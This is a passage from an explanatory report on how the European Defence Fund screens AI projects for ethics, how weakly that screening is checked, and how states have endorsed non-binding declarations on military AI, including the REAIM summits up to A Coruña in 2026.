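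### Does tying ethics to money work?

A European Commission official has to complete the ethics procedure before signing a grant, and withholding money is much easier than punishing somebody afterwards. The Pentagon never found a way to enforce its own principles, so a contracting officer who ignored them could still sign a contract.

Grant applicants have good reason to agree to conditions. In an invented example, a consortium stands to receive €20 million, and an ethics condition would cost it €300,000 and bring it no benefit. If it refused before signing, it would lose the whole grant, so it agrees.

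Afterwards, the incentive to do the work depends on whether anyone checks. Even if the Commission would reclaim the full €20 million, a purely self-interested consortium would do the work only if the chance of being caught skipping it were above 1.5%.

The Commission checks work before it pays, which gives it leverage throughout a project. But in its own evaluation, project officers reported that they lacked access to project deliverables and called this a considerable challenge. Without test results, for example, an officer cannot confirm that anyone tested a classifier in snow.

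Outsiders can check even less. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, noted that the results of the ethics screenings are not public. The experts' names are also secret. The Ombudsman's *Ombudsman asks Commission how it ensures experts evaluating European Defence Fund proposals* (2023) announced an inquiry into possible conflicts of interest among the experts. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry in December 2024, deciding that no further investigation was justified. The inquiry did not examine the quality of the experts' ethical judgements.

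In May 2024 the campaign group European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT) asked the European Commission for all documents on the ethical and legal review of 101 funded projects, according to the correspondence in ENAAT's *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund*. The Commission interpreted this as a request for four general documents, one of them already public, and refused to release the other three. It released them in August after an appeal. None was a review of an individual project, and Brunet reports that they amount to little more than lists of treaties and references.

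Brunet calls the applicants' self-assessments "a box-ticking exercise" and wants independent, non-military experts to examine every AI system in the fund. He opposes the fund itself, so probably no screening procedure would satisfy him. But his criticism of the self-assessments is fair, because the Commission's experts depend heavily on what applicants tell them. The Commission also requires all its outside experts to hold a security clearance, which protects secrets but probably excludes many of the academics and campaigners who would be most sceptical of a company's answers.

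The conditions have not put companies off. The fund received 140 proposals in 2021 and nearly 300 in 2024, according to the European Commission's *The European Defence Fund* (2025). This is somewhat reassuring for defence ministries that worry about losing suppliers, but it could mean either that companies can manage the ethical conditions or that the conditions require little of them.

The arrangement will need a new legal basis soon. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would repeal the 2021 regulation and make defence research part of a larger competitiveness fund. National governments agreed much of their negotiating position in June 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation establishing European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026). The bar on autonomous weapons will continue to apply to new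 grants only if the final law repeats it.

### What allied forces have received

None of the fund's own projects had finished by June 2025, so its ethics rules could not yet have affected a fielded system. Several countries do use technology from the smaller EU programmes that came before it.

Belgium and the Netherlands have jointly ordered 12 minehunting ships that carry uncrewed, partly autonomous equipment developed with EU support. The ships are a poor test of whether ethical principles change practice. Their equipment searches for mines, not people, so the bar on autonomous weapons would not affect it. A navy would also demand reliable minehunting without an ethics policy, because a missed mine can sink a ship.

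Ukrainian forces have autonomous surveillance and threat-recognition software from AI4DEF, an EU-funded project. The software sounds similar to the drone classifier. If such software mistakes a farm truck for a military one, the consequences depend on what Ukrainian soldiers do with the label.

EU funding can affect a product's design and testing much more than its use, because the funding agreement binds the companies that receive the grant, not the army that later uses the product. If the EU required a consortium to test its classifier in snow, every buyer would benefit. But a requirement that an analyst check each image would not bind another country's army using the software unless that army adopted the same rule.

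### The Political Declaration and the summits

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023. The declaration is not legally binding and largely follows the Pentagon's 2020 principles. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsers agree to release "appropriate" information about how they carry it out, which leaves each government to decide how much to reveal.

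The declaration was separate from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which began in The Hague that week. Each summit has produced its own non-binding text.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 by July |

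Support fell steeply in 2026, when only 35 of the 85 countries at the REAIM summit endorsed its text (Pandey, 2026, *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*). It was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China supported, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school.

The United States refused to sign the declaration less than a month after Hegseth's memo on AI. The administration may have thought that the text could restrict it in some way, or it may have wanted to show that it had broken with its predecessor's approach. Either reason would mean that signing a non-binding text has some political disadvantage, at least for a government that disagrees with it.

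The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 24 of NATO's 32 members as endorsers, including Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Australia is also listed. The eight NATO members not listed are the United States, Poland, Slovakia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro and North Macedonia, although the alliance as a whole has adopted its own principles.

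Delegates said that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe made some countries hesitant to sign (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). This could explain why the text was not signed by Poland and the Baltic states, which rely heavily on American protection against Russia, though Finland has a long border with Russia and did endorse it. Five of the countries that did not sign are EU members that voted for the fund's binding rule on autonomous weapons, so their not signing is weak evidence that they object to limits on military AI.

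An endorsement is equally weak evidence that a country has changed anything. A government could give better evidence by naming a programme it tested differently, restricted or cancelled because of one of these texts. Even then, the cause might be hard to establish. Britain endorsed the 2026 text and has detailed requirements in JSP 936, but those requirements implement principles it published before the first summit.

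The summits' agenda suggests that much of this work remains. Three years after the first summit, the A Coruña text made it a priority to put responsible AI principles into practice, according to UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute.
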